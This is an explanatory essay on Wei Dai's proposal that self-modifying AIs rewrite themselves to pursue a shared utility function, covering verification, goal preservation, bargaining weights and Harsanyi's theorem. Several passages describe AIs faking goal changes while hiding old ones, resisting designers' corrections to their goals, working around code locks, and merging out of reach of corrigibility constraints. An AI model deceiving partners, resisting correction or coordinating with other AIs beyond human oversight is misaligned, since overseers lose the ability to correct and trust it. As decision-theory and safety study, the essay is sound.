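# Self-modifying agents that agree to share one utility function: enforcement, verification and the trusted third party

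## The 2008 proposal and the ideas it uses

A self-modifying agent can rewrite its own program, including the part that sets its goals. Decision theorists usually represent those goals by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and assume that the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Two such agents with different goals can fight, trade or avoid each other. Unlike people, they may also be able to rewrite themselves so that both pursue the same compromise goal.

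Wei Dai raised this option on 16 July 2008 on SL4, a mailing list about the prospect of superhuman artificial intelligence. Dai had earlier written the Crypto++ programming library and designed b-money, a digital cash scheme that the Bitcoin white paper later cited, according to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. Dai's *trade or merge?* (2008) is only a few hundred words long. Much of it concerns a related idea, in which two AIs build a new AI to replace them both, and the rewriting proposal takes up a single paragraph.

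### Two companies and two AIs

Dai began with two corporations that could gain from working together. They can trade or merge, and both options involve overhead. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts. They also miss some deals because each side knows things that the other does not. For example, a supplier with unreliable machines keeps quiet about them, the buyer suspects as much, and the two never sign a contract that would have profited both.

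A merger gets rid of some of this, since a single firm has no need to sue itself, but it raises agency costs. These are the losses that owners bear because the people who run the business have interests of their own. Managers build empires and staff shirk. The owners pay for audits and bonus schemes to limit the damage, and some damage remains after they have paid. (The economist's "agent" is someone who acts on another's behalf. Everywhere else below, an agent is simply anything that makes decisions.)

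Dai thought that two AIs face the same choice, but without one of the costs. They merge by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions and giving it all their information and physical assets. Nobody has to police the new AI's private interests, because it has only the interests its builders gave it. The builders have to check once, during construction, that it will pursue the agreed function, whereas a company's shareholders have to keep checking for as long as the company exists.

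An example with invented figures shows why this matters. Suppose trading costs a pair of firms 10 units a year, and a merger would save the 10 but add 12 a year in agency costs. The firms stay separate. Now suppose two AIs also lose 10 a year by trading, but can merge for a one-off cost of 30, which covers building the new AI under careful supervision, and have no agency costs afterwards. They break even after three years and are 10 better off in every year that follows. With a long enough future, almost any one-off cost is worth paying. But this conclusion depends on the merged AI having no annual agency costs, which Dai asserted more than argued for. If the new AI's goals could drift, or its parts could develop different goals, those costs would return.

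From this comparison, Dai concluded that any society of AIs may voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single decision-making agency at the highest level with no rival able to oppose it.

### Changing the minds and leaving the assets where they are

Dai argued that a group of minds that cannot merge but can modify themselves can agree that each will rewrite itself to maximise one combined utility function. Dai expected this mutual modification to work "just as well as merging" if someone or something can enforce and verify the agreement. Dai called the result "voluntary borgification", after the Borg, the collective mind in *Star Trek*.

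Agents can cooperate in three ways. In trade, they keep their own goals and assets and exchange favours. In a merger, one new mind holds everything, so the old minds have nothing left to cheat with. In mutual modification, the minds stay separate and keep their own assets, but their goals change.

That last difference makes the checking harder. Dai remarked that verifying a new AI while building it seems much easier than proving what source code an existing AI is running. When every party watches the new machine being built, there is little opportunity to substitute a different one. An existing mind could display one program and run another, or rewrite itself while keeping a hidden copy of its old goals. Mutual modification involves only existing minds, so it faces the problem that merging was meant to avoid. Dai was evidently thinking about this problem that week, since the *Timeline of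 Wei Dai publications* lists an SL4 thread titled "prove your source code" that Dai opened two days earlier.

Dai's suggested remedy was a trusted third party, an outside agent that all the parties rely on to hold assets, inspect the parties or punish cheating. Dai then noticed that combining groups this way may stop before it produces a singleton. Groups that have already combined can combine again, but when only two are left, there may be no outside agent to act as the third party.

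### Utility functions and Pareto optimality

Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that assigns utility 5 to one outcome and 0 to another values an even chance of each at 2.5, so it will give up that gamble for a guaranteed outcome with utility 3.

The numbers have no natural unit or zero. Doubling them all and adding 10 makes the sure thing worth 16 and the gamble 15, so the agent still chooses the sure thing. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant never changes a choice. But the unit matters when two agents' functions are added together, because an agent whose numbers happen to be ten times larger will dominate the total even if it doesn't care ten times as much about anything. A combined utility function therefore needs weights, which set how much each party's utility counts.

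Dai's argument also relies on the idea that cooperation can leave everyone better off. Economists call an outcome Pareto optimal if nobody can make one party better off without making another worse off. The definition also applies to policies, meaning whole plans of action, and *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) uses it this way to study how two parties might share control of one machine. Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, since an outcome in which one party takes everything usually satisfies it.

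### The prisoner's dilemma, before and after the rewrite

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case in which two agents do badly by each pursuing its own utility. Each player cooperates or defects without knowing the other's choice. The table uses the payoffs from *Cooperative AI*, a set of online teaching notes, and adds a column for their sum.

| A's choice | B's choice | A's utility | B's utility | Sum |
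|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for A whatever B does, and the same goes for B, so both defect and both get 1. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome from which neither player gains by switching alone. It is also the only outcome that is not Pareto optimal, since both players would get 3 if they both cooperated. The payoff of 1 each is the disagreement point, which is what the parties get if they reach no agreement.

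Suppose both players rewrite themselves to maximise the sum of their original utility functions. If B cooperates, the sum is 6 if A cooperates and 5 if A defects, so A cooperates. If B defects, the sum is 5 if A cooperates and 2 if A defects, so A still cooperates. B reasons the same way, so both cooperate and each gets 3 by its original utility function. Neither player has to monitor the other's moves, because neither wants to defect any more.

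If A rewrites itself and B only pretends to, A cooperates and B defects, so B gets 5 and A gets 0. If neither rewrites itself, each gets 1, as before. The choice between rewriting and pretending has the same four pairs of payoffs as the choice between cooperating and defecting, so a B that cares only about its original utility will pretend. The agreement to escape the prisoner's dilemma is thus itself a prisoner's dilemma, unless the parties can make an enforceable commitment, a promise that the promiser cannot profitably break because breaking it is impossible or brings punishment. Contracts and institutional rules sometimes make such commitments possible for people. Dai's proviso about enforcing and verifying the agreement serves the same purpose.

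The wrong weights can also leave one party worse off than if it had refused the deal. If A's utility has weight 0.7 and B's has weight 0.3, mutual cooperation scores 3, but A defecting while B cooperates scores 3.5, so two agents that have both faithfully adopted the combined function will choose the second outcome. B then gets 0 by its original utility, when it could have had 1 by refusing to sign. In this game, mutual cooperation is the best outcome by the combined function only if both weights are between 0.4 and 0.6. Because utilities have no natural unit, the parties must also agree on a common scale before "equal weights" means anything.

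### The argument in premises

Dai did not set the argument out in steps, but it comes apart into five premises and a conclusion, with a rider.

1. Optimising jointly beats trade or conflict for every party.
2. The minds can rewrite their own goals.
3. Some combined utility function is acceptable to all of them.
4. The parties can verify that everyone has adopted it, and can enforce the agreement.
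5. There is a third party whom all of them trust.

Therefore mutual modification works as well as merging. The rider is that premise 5 fails when only two groups remain.

Dai's wording was "say with the help of a trusted third party", so the third party in premise 5 is one example of how the parties might satisfy premise 4. If they can verify and enforce the agreement some other way, they don't need premise 5. The rider that the process may halt at two groups therefore depends on the claim that only an outsider can verify and enforce the agreement.

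Less than two months after the July message, Dai raised a difficulty for premise 3 in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), which describes pairs of AIs that would each refuse to merge into the kind of AI the message had proposed. The July message had already hinted at a complication in a note for "nit-picking decision theorists", which explained that the combined agent would average the parties' priors (the probabilities they start with) as well as their utility functions.

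All five premises also assume that minds have utility functions to combine. Dai had argued against equating intelligence with optimisation in an earlier post, and saw the tension. Dai replied that an intelligence may have some goals that do not fit the optimisation model, such as answering certain philosophical questions, but that once it has satisfied these, its work on the remaining goals can count as optimisation. That is a fair reply only if the agent can finish with the goals that do not fit. A mind that expects to keep revising its view of what is worth wanting has a reason not to fix its goals by treaty, and Dai's message does not cover that case.

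### What became of the idea

Tim Freeman, another contributor to SL4, proposed a way to solve the verification problem. An agent that wants to prove what program it runs can consent to its own replacement. Both parties watch a successor being built and see which program goes into it. The old agent then shuts down and passes its resources to the successor. Dai saw that this becomes a merger if the other party also shuts down and passes its resources to the same successor.

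Dai made that the focus of a July 2009 post on LessWrong, a forum that many of the same people had joined. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, had suggested studying AIs on the assumption that they know each other's source code. Dai proposed assuming instead that they can build a joint machine, and conjectured that either assumption makes the same agreements possible. The reasoning was that agents able to read one another's code would probably all adopt the same decision procedure, and that machines running the same procedure amount to a single machine in several places. Dai wrote that either technology would let AIs enforce agreements without a trusted third party. If the technology works as described, that removes the reason for stopping at two groups.

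The 2009 post also changed the method for designing the joint machine. Dai had come to think that averaging probabilities and utilities was the wrong starting point, and turned to cooperative game theory, which assumes that agreements can be enforced and deals with how the parties divide the gains. Such a solution gives each AI enough reason to join, which a plain average may not. Researchers have meanwhile developed the source-code approach into a subject called open source game theory. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* describes nine programs that search for proofs about each other's code before they act, and gives machine-checked proofs of how they play against one another.

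Dai returned to strategy in 2019 with *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, which draws two consequences from the assumption that AIs can merge their utility functions. The first is that AIs able to merge their values would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that humans could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept that peace with the same laws that protect human property. The second is that corrigible AIs, which let a human shut them down or alter them, could not easily merge with AIs that lack the same restriction, and might lose out in competition with AIs that can.

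Readers of the 2019 post objected that advanced AIs may have no explicit utility function, or may have one so entangled with the rest of a neural network that nobody can extract it. Dai answered that AIs that improve themselves will probably end up with a stable, explicit representation of their values, partly because it makes them harder to manipulate, and that AIs without one could still negotiate over the values of a jointly built successor. The second argument is stronger because it does not depend on a forecast of how minds develop, but it applies only to merging. Mutual modification requires each existing AI to find its own goals and replace them, which is impossible for an AI that cannot locate them.

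Later discussion on the forum divided the problem into bargaining and enforcement. Bargaining settles which Pareto optimal outcome the parties will aim for, and enforcement makes sure that nobody cheats. Premise 3 concerns bargaining, and premises 4 and 5 concern enforcement. The participant who proposed the division thought that enforcement would be easy enough for AIs but bargaining would be hard, mainly because nobody has a satisfactory way to distinguish a tough bargain from extortion. Dai thought enforcement was the bigger problem for humans. Large companies, for example, waste effort on shirking and infighting even though everyone could agree that less of both would be better, because no one can enforce a deal to stop.

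The two halves are also less separate than they look, as Dai's example about war shows. Country A would defeat country B with probability 0.9, both countries know this, and a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save that money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over B on nine of the ten faces. But if nothing binds A to the result, A can lose the roll, go to war anyway, and still win with probability 0.9. That raises B's chance of being conquered from 0.9 to 0.99, so B has no reason to roll. The deal fails because the countries have no way to hold A to the result, even though they both know the odds and the die gives each the same chance as war would.

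## Why an agent would change its own goals

Dai's proposal requires agents that are able and willing to rewrite their own goals. According to a standard argument, they would not be willing, because an agent can only judge the result of adopting a new goal by the goal it has now. Suppose an agent wants as many trees as possible, and somebody offers to make it want as many statues as possible. The agent can foresee that after the change it would clear forests to get at the marble. It still wants trees while it is deciding, so it gives no weight to the satisfaction it would later take in the statues, and it refuses.

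### Judging a new goal by the old one

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) lists goal preservation among the tendencies that advanced AI systems of any design will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If a random mutation or an arsonist changed its goal to burning them, it would work against everything it used to value. An agent that understands this will guard its utility function closely. Omohundro gave the talk in March 2008, four months before Dai's message.

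Bostrom (2012) called the same tendency "goal-content integrity" in *The Superintelligent Will* and considered it in a sense more fundamental than the drive to survive. A program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any particular copy, but good reason to ensure that the surviving copy has the same goal. The argument applies only to final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake. Agents often change their subgoals as they learn more.

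Both of these arguments are informal. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned the idea into a theorem and found that it holds only for agents that value the future in a particular way. In their model, the agent chooses at each step both an action in the world and the utility function it will use at the next step. It can always keep its current function. The agent scores every step between 0 and 1 and discounts later steps by a factor γ below 1, so a constant score of *s* is worth *s*/(1 − γ) in total.

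The running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent type a command that resets its utility function to 1, whatever happens on the board. For illustration, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent averages 0.5 per step by its original utility function while it is trying to win, but 0.1 after it stops trying. The table gives the value of each choice, counted from the move after the reset.

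| How the agent values the future | Keep the goal | Reset it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever utility function it will have at the time ("hedonistic") | 5 | 10 | Resets |
| By its present function, assuming its play will not change ("ignorant") | 5 | 5 | Either |
| By its present function, allowing for how its play will change ("realistic") | 5 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

According to the theorem, if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later rewrites itself into will choose equally well by its original utility function, in every situation it actually reaches. It may still make itself faster, but it will not give itself a goal that leads to worse choices by the old one. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is a problem for designers, since a realistic agent with a badly specified goal will resist their attempts to fix it.

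Hedonistic agents would be unsuitable for Dai's proposal. They change goals readily, so one that had just adopted the combined utility function could replace it with a constant one a minute later. An ignorant agent does not see that its goals affect its later behaviour, so it has no reason to honour a treaty about them. The parties therefore have to be realistic agents, but in the theorem these are the agents that refuse to change their goals.

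Everitt and colleagues' theorem assumes that what an agent observes can depend on what it does in the world, but not on how it has modified itself. They describe this assumption as mainly technical and think it reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. But it means that nobody outside can see a change of goals and respond to it, which is what the parties to Dai's agreement do. The theorem no longer applies once others can look inside the agent. A realistic agent still judges a new goal by its old one, but it now has to consider how others will treat it after the change, and that can make changing goals the better choice.

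The model also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. A forum post, *Self-modification as a game theory problem*, argues that this can be hard to know, because a future self may be as complex as the present one and so about as hard to predict as a rival. The post recommends judging a proposed modification with the same reasoning one would use in a game against another player. A reader replied that the agent can at least build its successor in a simulated world and inspect it there, which it cannot do with a rival. That helps, but an agent considering Dai's agreement still faces the risks that the other party will cheat and that its own rewrite will go wrong.

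### When others can see the change

Omohundro's talk allowed three exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might have a peculiar utility function that refers to its own contents, or it might delete part of its function to save storage space. Omohundro thought both unlikely to matter much. The third exception, which is more interesting, he credited to Carl Shulman. An agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge to its goals and let its opponent see the change.

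Suppose a raid costs the victim 4 and gains the raider 4, and that retaliation would cost the victim a further 2 and the raider 6. A victim that cares only about its losses will not retaliate, because that would raise its loss from 4 to 6. The raider knows this and attacks. Now suppose the victim adds a term to its utility function that makes revenge worth 3. Retaliating after a raid then scores −3 and doing nothing scores −4, so the victim will retaliate. If the raider knows this, it expects a raid to leave it 2 worse off and does not attack. By its original utility function, the victim loses nothing instead of 4. But if the raider never learns of the new term, it attacks, the victim retaliates, and the victim loses 6 instead of the 4 it would have lost without the change.

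Bostrom's list of exceptions also includes changing one's goals to gain the trust of potential partners. An agent may miss out on good deals because its partners do not trust it to do its part. It could then adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let the partners verify that it has. Bostrom adds that agents able to change their goals flexibly and transparently could enforce deals among themselves this way. This is close to what Dai had in mind, though the new goal is narrower than a combined utility function. An agent that values keeping its word is bound only by its promises and otherwise pursues its old goals, whereas one that has adopted a combined utility function will consider the other party's interests even in situations that neither of them thought to mention.

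Philosophers had studied the human version of this problem long before. In a well-known case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a traveller stuck in the desert promises a driver a reward for a lift home. Once home, the traveller will be better off not paying. He never knowingly does what is worse for himself and cannot lie convincingly, so the driver realises that he won't be paid and leaves him there overnight. A traveller disposed to keep promises even at a loss would have got home. Parfit (2001) found the same idea in the work of the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued that it would be better for us to be trustworthy because other people exclude the purely prudent from mutually beneficial agreements.

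The economist Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked which tastes would serve people best if they could choose them. Many markets fail because people cannot bind themselves to do things that will look unattractive later. Frank's model selects tastes for their ability to solve that problem, and these tastes are very different from those in conventional models of rational choice. Other people must also be able to detect them. Blushing when you lie is embarrassing, but being known to blush can be a great advantage in deals that require trust.

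All of these cases depend on other agents. A mind strong enough to ignore everyone else gains nothing by changing its goals for their benefit, and a mind whose goals nobody can read can't show others that it has changed them. Otherwise, an agent that can rewrite itself may even face some pressure to do so. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often rely on reputation. But a cheat that can rewrite itself could win back trust by visibly changing its goals, so reputation does less to deter it. And when everyone knows that an agent could easily make itself honest, its failure to do so looks suspicious.

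### Why visibility is not enough

In the earlier example, deciding whether to adopt the sum of both players' utilities was itself a prisoner's dilemma, because B could pretend to adopt it and exploit A. It remains one even when both players can see everything, because B gains just as much by refusing openly. If A has adopted the sum, A sees that B is going to defect and cooperates anyway, because giving up 1 so that B gets 4 more increases the sum.

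Macintosh (1991), in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, objected to a proposal by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen had described "other-regarding" preferences that rank mutual cooperation first, cooperating alone second, defecting alone third and mutual defection last. Adding up the payoffs in the example gives almost the same ranking, with scores of 6, 5, 5 and 2. He argued that people who had such preferences, or acted as if they did, would do better even by their original selfish preferences. Macintosh agreed that the pair would do better but denied that this gives either person a reason to change. If I change and you do not, you can exploit me, and if you do change, I would do better to keep my selfish preferences and exploit you.

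The risk to an agent that adopts the sum alone depends on the payoffs. Suppose A loses 4 when it cooperates with a defector, instead of getting 0, and everything else stays the same. The sum is then 1 if A cooperates while B defects, and 2 if both defect. An A that maximises the sum will now defect against a known defector and get 1, the same as it would have got without changing. A therefore loses nothing by adopting the sum openly, as long as it knows whether B has adopted it too, and it gains if B has and both expect cooperation. But if B convinces A that it has adopted the sum when it has not, A cooperates and loses 4, whereas under the original payoffs it would have got 0.

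Other changes of preference are easier to justify. *The Benefits of Coarse Preferences* (Halpern, Heller and Winter, 2023) studies players who commit to ignoring some differences between payoffs. Each player, knowing its real payoffs, first chooses how coarsely to sort them. The players then see each other's choices and play the game. The paper cites Güth and Yaari (1992) and Heifetz and colleagues (2007) among earlier studies of commitments that may work by making changed preferences visible.

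One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 10 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 11 while the other player gets 0. If both players treat all payoffs of 10 or more as equally good, defecting against a cooperator is no better than cooperating, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Against a defector, a player with these coarser preferences still defects, because 1 is better than 0. A player that visibly keeps its finer preferences will therefore either meet defection and get 1 or cooperate anyway and get 10, so it has no reason to keep them.

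Coarse preferences also have a weakness. A player that is indifferent between 10 and 11 has no positive reason to cooperate, whereas a player that maximises the sum strictly prefers to. But unlike the player that maximises the sum, the player with coarse preferences adjusts its conduct to what it sees in the other player, and visibility changes the incentives only if somebody responds in this way.

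Macintosh's own solution also makes cooperation conditional. The agent should acquire preferences for cooperating only with those who have similar conditional preferences, and for defecting against everyone else, including those who cooperate unconditionally. It could therefore defect against a mind that had adopted the plain sum. In Dai's proposal, the condition has to come earlier, through an agreement that neither party changes unless the other does. Enforcing that agreement is a separate problem.

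How reliable the checking has to be depends on the payoffs. Suppose A rewrites itself only if B passes an inspection, and the inspection exposes a pretender with probability *p*. If A catches B, neither rewrites itself and B gets 1. Otherwise B gets 5. Pretending therefore gives B 5 − 4*p* on average, which is less than the 3 from honest adoption when *p* is above one half. In the example from Halpern and colleagues, the temptation is much smaller. A player that secretly keeps its fine preferences expects 11 − 10*p* instead of 10, so a one-in-ten chance of detection removes the gain. They also prove that their results hold under imperfect observation if the chance of seeing a deviation is high enough. If that chance is close to zero, coarse preferences can support only the ordinary equilibria of the game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

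There are also games in which changing preferences hardly helps. Halpern and colleagues show that when one player's gain is always the other's loss, coarsening cannot improve on the ordinary value of the game. A commitment that helped one side would hurt the other, which would do better to ignore it. Players whose interests already coincide can coordinate without changing their preferences. Dai's agreement is for the many cases in between, where the parties can gain by cooperating but can also gain at each other's expense.

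### Promising, acting as if, and changing

A party that wants to be trusted could promise a particular action, keep its goals but act from now on as if it had the combined ones, or replace its goals with the combined ones. A bare promise fails because the other party doesn't believe it will be kept, which is why the traveller spends the night in the desert. Acting as if one had the combined goals is a stronger alternative to adopting them, because an agent that can do this reliably in every situation seems not to need new goals.

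The formal work gives this objection some support. Everitt and colleagues observe that, at least where agents cannot modify themselves, any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that assigns full utility to following the policy and none to departing from it. An outside observer might therefore be unable to tell a new policy from a new goal. Bostrom considers agents that treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Such an agent might adopt an altruistic goal because doing so suggests that the others have adopted one too, but he concedes that it could get an equivalent result by choosing at each moment to act as if it had the goal.

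Macintosh objects that Gauthier's disposition to cooperate with those similarly disposed leaves the agent's underlying preferences unchanged, so the agent still has a reason to defect. Suppose you cooperate because you see that I have this disposition. My preferences are the same as before, so my best option is now to drop the disposition and defect. You could foresee this, so you would not have cooperated in the first place. If I make the disposition irrevocable, I will cooperate, but in Macintosh's view I am then forced to act irrationally. Changing the preferences themselves removes the conflict, because cooperating is then what I most want to do.

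A trading partner may not care whether an AI's cooperation is forced or rational, though the distinction matters to philosophers. A cooperative routine would be enough if it were really permanent, but Omohundro's talk gives a practical reason to change the AI's goals instead. Designers might try to stop a system from improving itself by locking its code or giving it an aversion to self-modification. Omohundro expected a capable system to treat these barriers as problems to solve, for instance by building a separate agent to do what it cannot do itself. An agent would have the same motive to get around a routine that forbids profitable cheating for as long as it kept its old goals. Once it has really adopted the combined function, that motive is gone, and the goal-preservation argument supports the agreement, since going back to the old goals would be a loss by the new ones.

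The objection therefore succeeds against a strong version of Dai's second premise. Minds that can commit to a policy and follow it even when it no longer benefits them could cooperate without changing their goals. Programs that cooperate by proving facts about each other's code are small examples. But minds that reconsider at each step what best serves their goals will stop acting as if those goals had changed just when cooperation depends on it. Acting this way may also be harder to verify than an actual change of goals, because an inspector who finds the old goals still in place has to establish that nothing the agent later thinks of will lead it to act on them again.

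Really changing goals has drawbacks that pretending to change them does not. Macintosh raises a puzzle in a note: if I give up my preferences in order to satisfy them, how does getting what I used to want satisfy preferences I no longer have? This is not much of a problem for the agent that wanted trees, because the trees will be there whether or not anyone wants them, but it is a real problem for an agent whose goal was its own satisfaction.

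An agent that changes its goals will also judge every later offer by the new ones. Suppose the tree agent would get 60 trees on its own. It joins the statue agent, and both rewrite themselves to give equal weight to trees and statues. Together they can expect 100 of each, which scores 100 by the combined function. Then a powerful stranger who hates trees offers them 250 statues if they will rewrite themselves again to care only about statues and give up the trees. That scores 125, so both accept. Each rewrite was an improvement by the goals the agents held at the time, but the tree agent ends up with no trees. It could have guarded against this by insisting from the start on a clause forbidding any later rewrite that would be worse by its original goal. The statue agent would have had reason to resist that clause, since it would have ruled out the stranger's 250 statues.

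## What a combined utility function is

When the tree agent and the statue agent agreed to value trees and statues equally, they adopted a weighted sum. For two parties with utility functions *U*₁ and *U*₂, the weighted sum is

*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights and neither is negative. Doubling both weights changes no choice, so the parties can always rescale them to add up to 1, which gives the weighted average in Dai's message. Expected values add up in the same way. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a plan that gives the first party an expected utility of 10 and the second 5 scores 8.

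The parties need to adopt the same weights, even though each might prefer weights that favour its own goal. Suppose two agents adopt different compromise functions, so that the first values a tree at three statues and the second values a statue at three trees. The first gives up two statues to get one more tree, and the second gives up two trees to get one more statue. Each has gained by its own function, but together they have lost a tree and a statue. If they shared one function, at least one of the swaps would have lowered its value, whatever the weights, so they would not have made both. Oesterheld, writing about cooperation between civilisations in distant parts of a very large universe, likewise argues that collaborators get the full gains from trade only if they all maximise the same weighted sum.

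### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities, as opposed to combining them in some other way, comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, was defending utilitarianism, but the mathematics applies to any group. A lottery here means any assignment of probabilities to outcomes. As stated by Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, the theorem has three premises:

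1. The group's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. Each member's ranking obeys them too.
3. If every member thinks one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If some member also thinks it strictly better, so does the group.

It follows that the group ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, with every weight positive. Choosing the weights is equivalent to choosing a scale for each member's utility function. Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* gives a version without the second half of premise 3, where some weights can be zero and the group may therefore ignore a member completely.

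A small case from *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism* shows how the proof works. The outcome (2, 0) gives one member of a group utility 2 and the other 0. A fair coin toss between (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives each member an expected utility of 1, the same as (1, 1), so both members are indifferent between the toss and (1, 1). The group must therefore be indifferent too. If the group treats its members alike, it also ranks (2, 0) and (0, 2) equally, and by expected utility theory a toss between two equally good outcomes is as good as either. So (2, 0) is as good as (1, 1), and only the total matters. Without the assumption of equal treatment, the same reasoning leads to a weighted total.

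Other rules can make everyone worse off. Suppose two people build an AI to maximise the utility of whichever of them ends up with less. The AI can give them utilities of (1, 1) for certain or toss a coin between (3, 0) and (0, 3). Someone always gets 0 from the toss, so the AI chooses (1, 1), even though both people would prefer the toss, which gives each an expected utility of 1.5. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* draws this lesson for an AI meant to serve many people, and recommends that people who dislike adding up utilities learn to like it. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to give an AI the goals that humanity would have on reflection.

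The most familiar objection to Harsanyi matters little to two AIs negotiating a treaty. Amartya Sen and John Weymark argued that utilities derived from choices between lotteries may not measure well-being, so adding them up may not be utilitarianism, but each AI only wants a good result by the function it actually maximises. Harsanyi's premises are a bigger worry. Premise 3 causes trouble if the members disagree about probabilities, and Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that the theorem does not extend from known risks to uncertainty in general. Premise 1 is that the group ranks lotteries as a single rational agent would, and a pair of AIs could reasonably ask why it should.

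### The supporting line

A second argument for the weighted sum assumes only that the parties want a Pareto optimal policy and can choose between policies by lottery, not that the group is rational.

Each policy can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the first party's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis. Tossing a coin to choose between two policies gives the point halfway between theirs, and other odds give the other points on the line segment joining them. The available points therefore form a region with no dents or holes. If a policy is Pareto optimal, no available point lies above and to the right of its point, since any point there would be better for both parties. Because the region has no dents, some straight line passes through the policy's point with the whole region on one side and all the points that are better for both parties on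 the other. The line slopes downwards or, in extreme cases, is horizontal or vertical. Along it, *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ is constant for some pair of non-negative weights, and no available point has a higher value, so the policy maximises that weighted sum.

Suppose three policies give the parties utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (7, 7). The policy giving (7, 7) has the highest weighted sum whenever the first party's weight is between 0.3 and 0.7. If (4, 4) replaces (7, 7), it never has the highest weighted sum, because one of the other two policies always scores at least 5. If lotteries were not allowed, (4, 4) would still be Pareto optimal and the argument would fail. When they are allowed, a coin toss between the other two policies gives expected utilities of (5, 5), which both parties prefer.

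The argument shows that suitable weights exist for any Pareto optimal policy, but not that the parties found the policy by choosing weights, or that the weights pick out that policy alone. Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of energy and each AI's utility is the square root of its share. Equal weights give them 50 each, and weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give about 69 and 31. Each division has its own weights because the edge of the region is curved. If each AI's utility is instead equal to its share, the edge is a straight line. Any weight above 0.5 then gives the first AI all 100 units, and with equal weights every division has the same weighted sum.

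### Weights need a scale

Suppose A's utility function gives 10 to outcome X and 0 to outcome Y, while B's gives 0 to X and 6 to Y. With equal weights, X wins by 10 to 6. If B doubles all its numbers, Y wins by 12 to 10, and the parties would have to halve B's weight to restore the original result. They must therefore specify in the treaty which version of each function the weights apply to. Adding a constant to either function doesn't change which outcome wins, because it changes every outcome's score by the same amount.

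One remedy is to rescale each function so that its worst outcome scores 0 and its best scores 1. In the example, X and Y then tie. But suppose there is also a disaster that B rates at −94 and A rates at 0. B's scale now runs from −94 to 6, so X scores 0.94 for B and Y scores 1. A's scores are still 1 and 0, so X now wins by 1.94 to 1 because of an outcome that neither party would choose. Other ways of rescaling have different effects, and a party that understands them will argue for the one that favors it.

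The AIs can combine their utility functions without settling the long dispute among philosophers and economists over whether one person's utility can be compared with another's. The parties to a treaty can negotiate how many units of B's function count for one of A's, just as traders can agree on an exchange rate between apples and oranges without knowing how much pleasure either fruit gives.

### Paperclips and staples

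In September 2008, Dai described two AIs that could not use a weighted average. One gets 1 util, or unit of utility, if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and otherwise gets nothing. The other gets 1 util if at least 60% becomes staples. At most one can succeed, and both could fail, for instance by fighting a ruinous war or by converting half the universe each. Both could therefore gain from an agreement.

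Suppose that if the AIs pool their resources, an attempt to make paperclips would succeed with probability 0.95 and an attempt to make staples with probability 0.94. The table gives each AI's expected utility and the weighted sum for two choices of weights.

| Policy | Paperclip AI | Staple AI | Sum with equal weights | Sum with weights of about 0.497 and 0.503 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips for certain | 0.95 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.4725 |
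| Staples for certain | 0 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.4725 |
| Fair coin | 0.475 | 0.47 | 0.4725 | 0.4725 |

An agent that gives the two utility functions equal weight will always make paperclips. The staple AI can work this out in advance, so it refuses to sign, although a fair coin would give it a 0.47 chance of success. Dai thought the staple AI should agree only if its chance of success was close to even. That is reasonable if the AIs are about equally strong, but the least each should accept is what it could expect without a deal. If the paperclip AI would succeed with probability 0.6 in a war and the staple AI with probability 0.2, both would accept a coin weighted to choose paperclips between about 63% and 79% of the time.

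Dai traced the problem to standard decision theory, in which an agent that maximises expected utility can never prefer a coin toss between two options to both of the options themselves. But to satisfy both AIs, the new agent would seemingly have to prefer the toss to guaranteed paperclips and also to guaranteed staples. Dai concluded that two "rational" AIs may be unable to agree to merge into a "rational" one, though they could merge into an "irrational" one.

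The AIs can avoid this by tossing the coin before they change anything. If it lands heads, both adopt the paperclip function, and if tails, both adopt the staple function. This gives them an even chance of the weights (1, 0) or (0, 1). Averaging the weights to (0.5, 0.5) would instead lead to paperclips every time.

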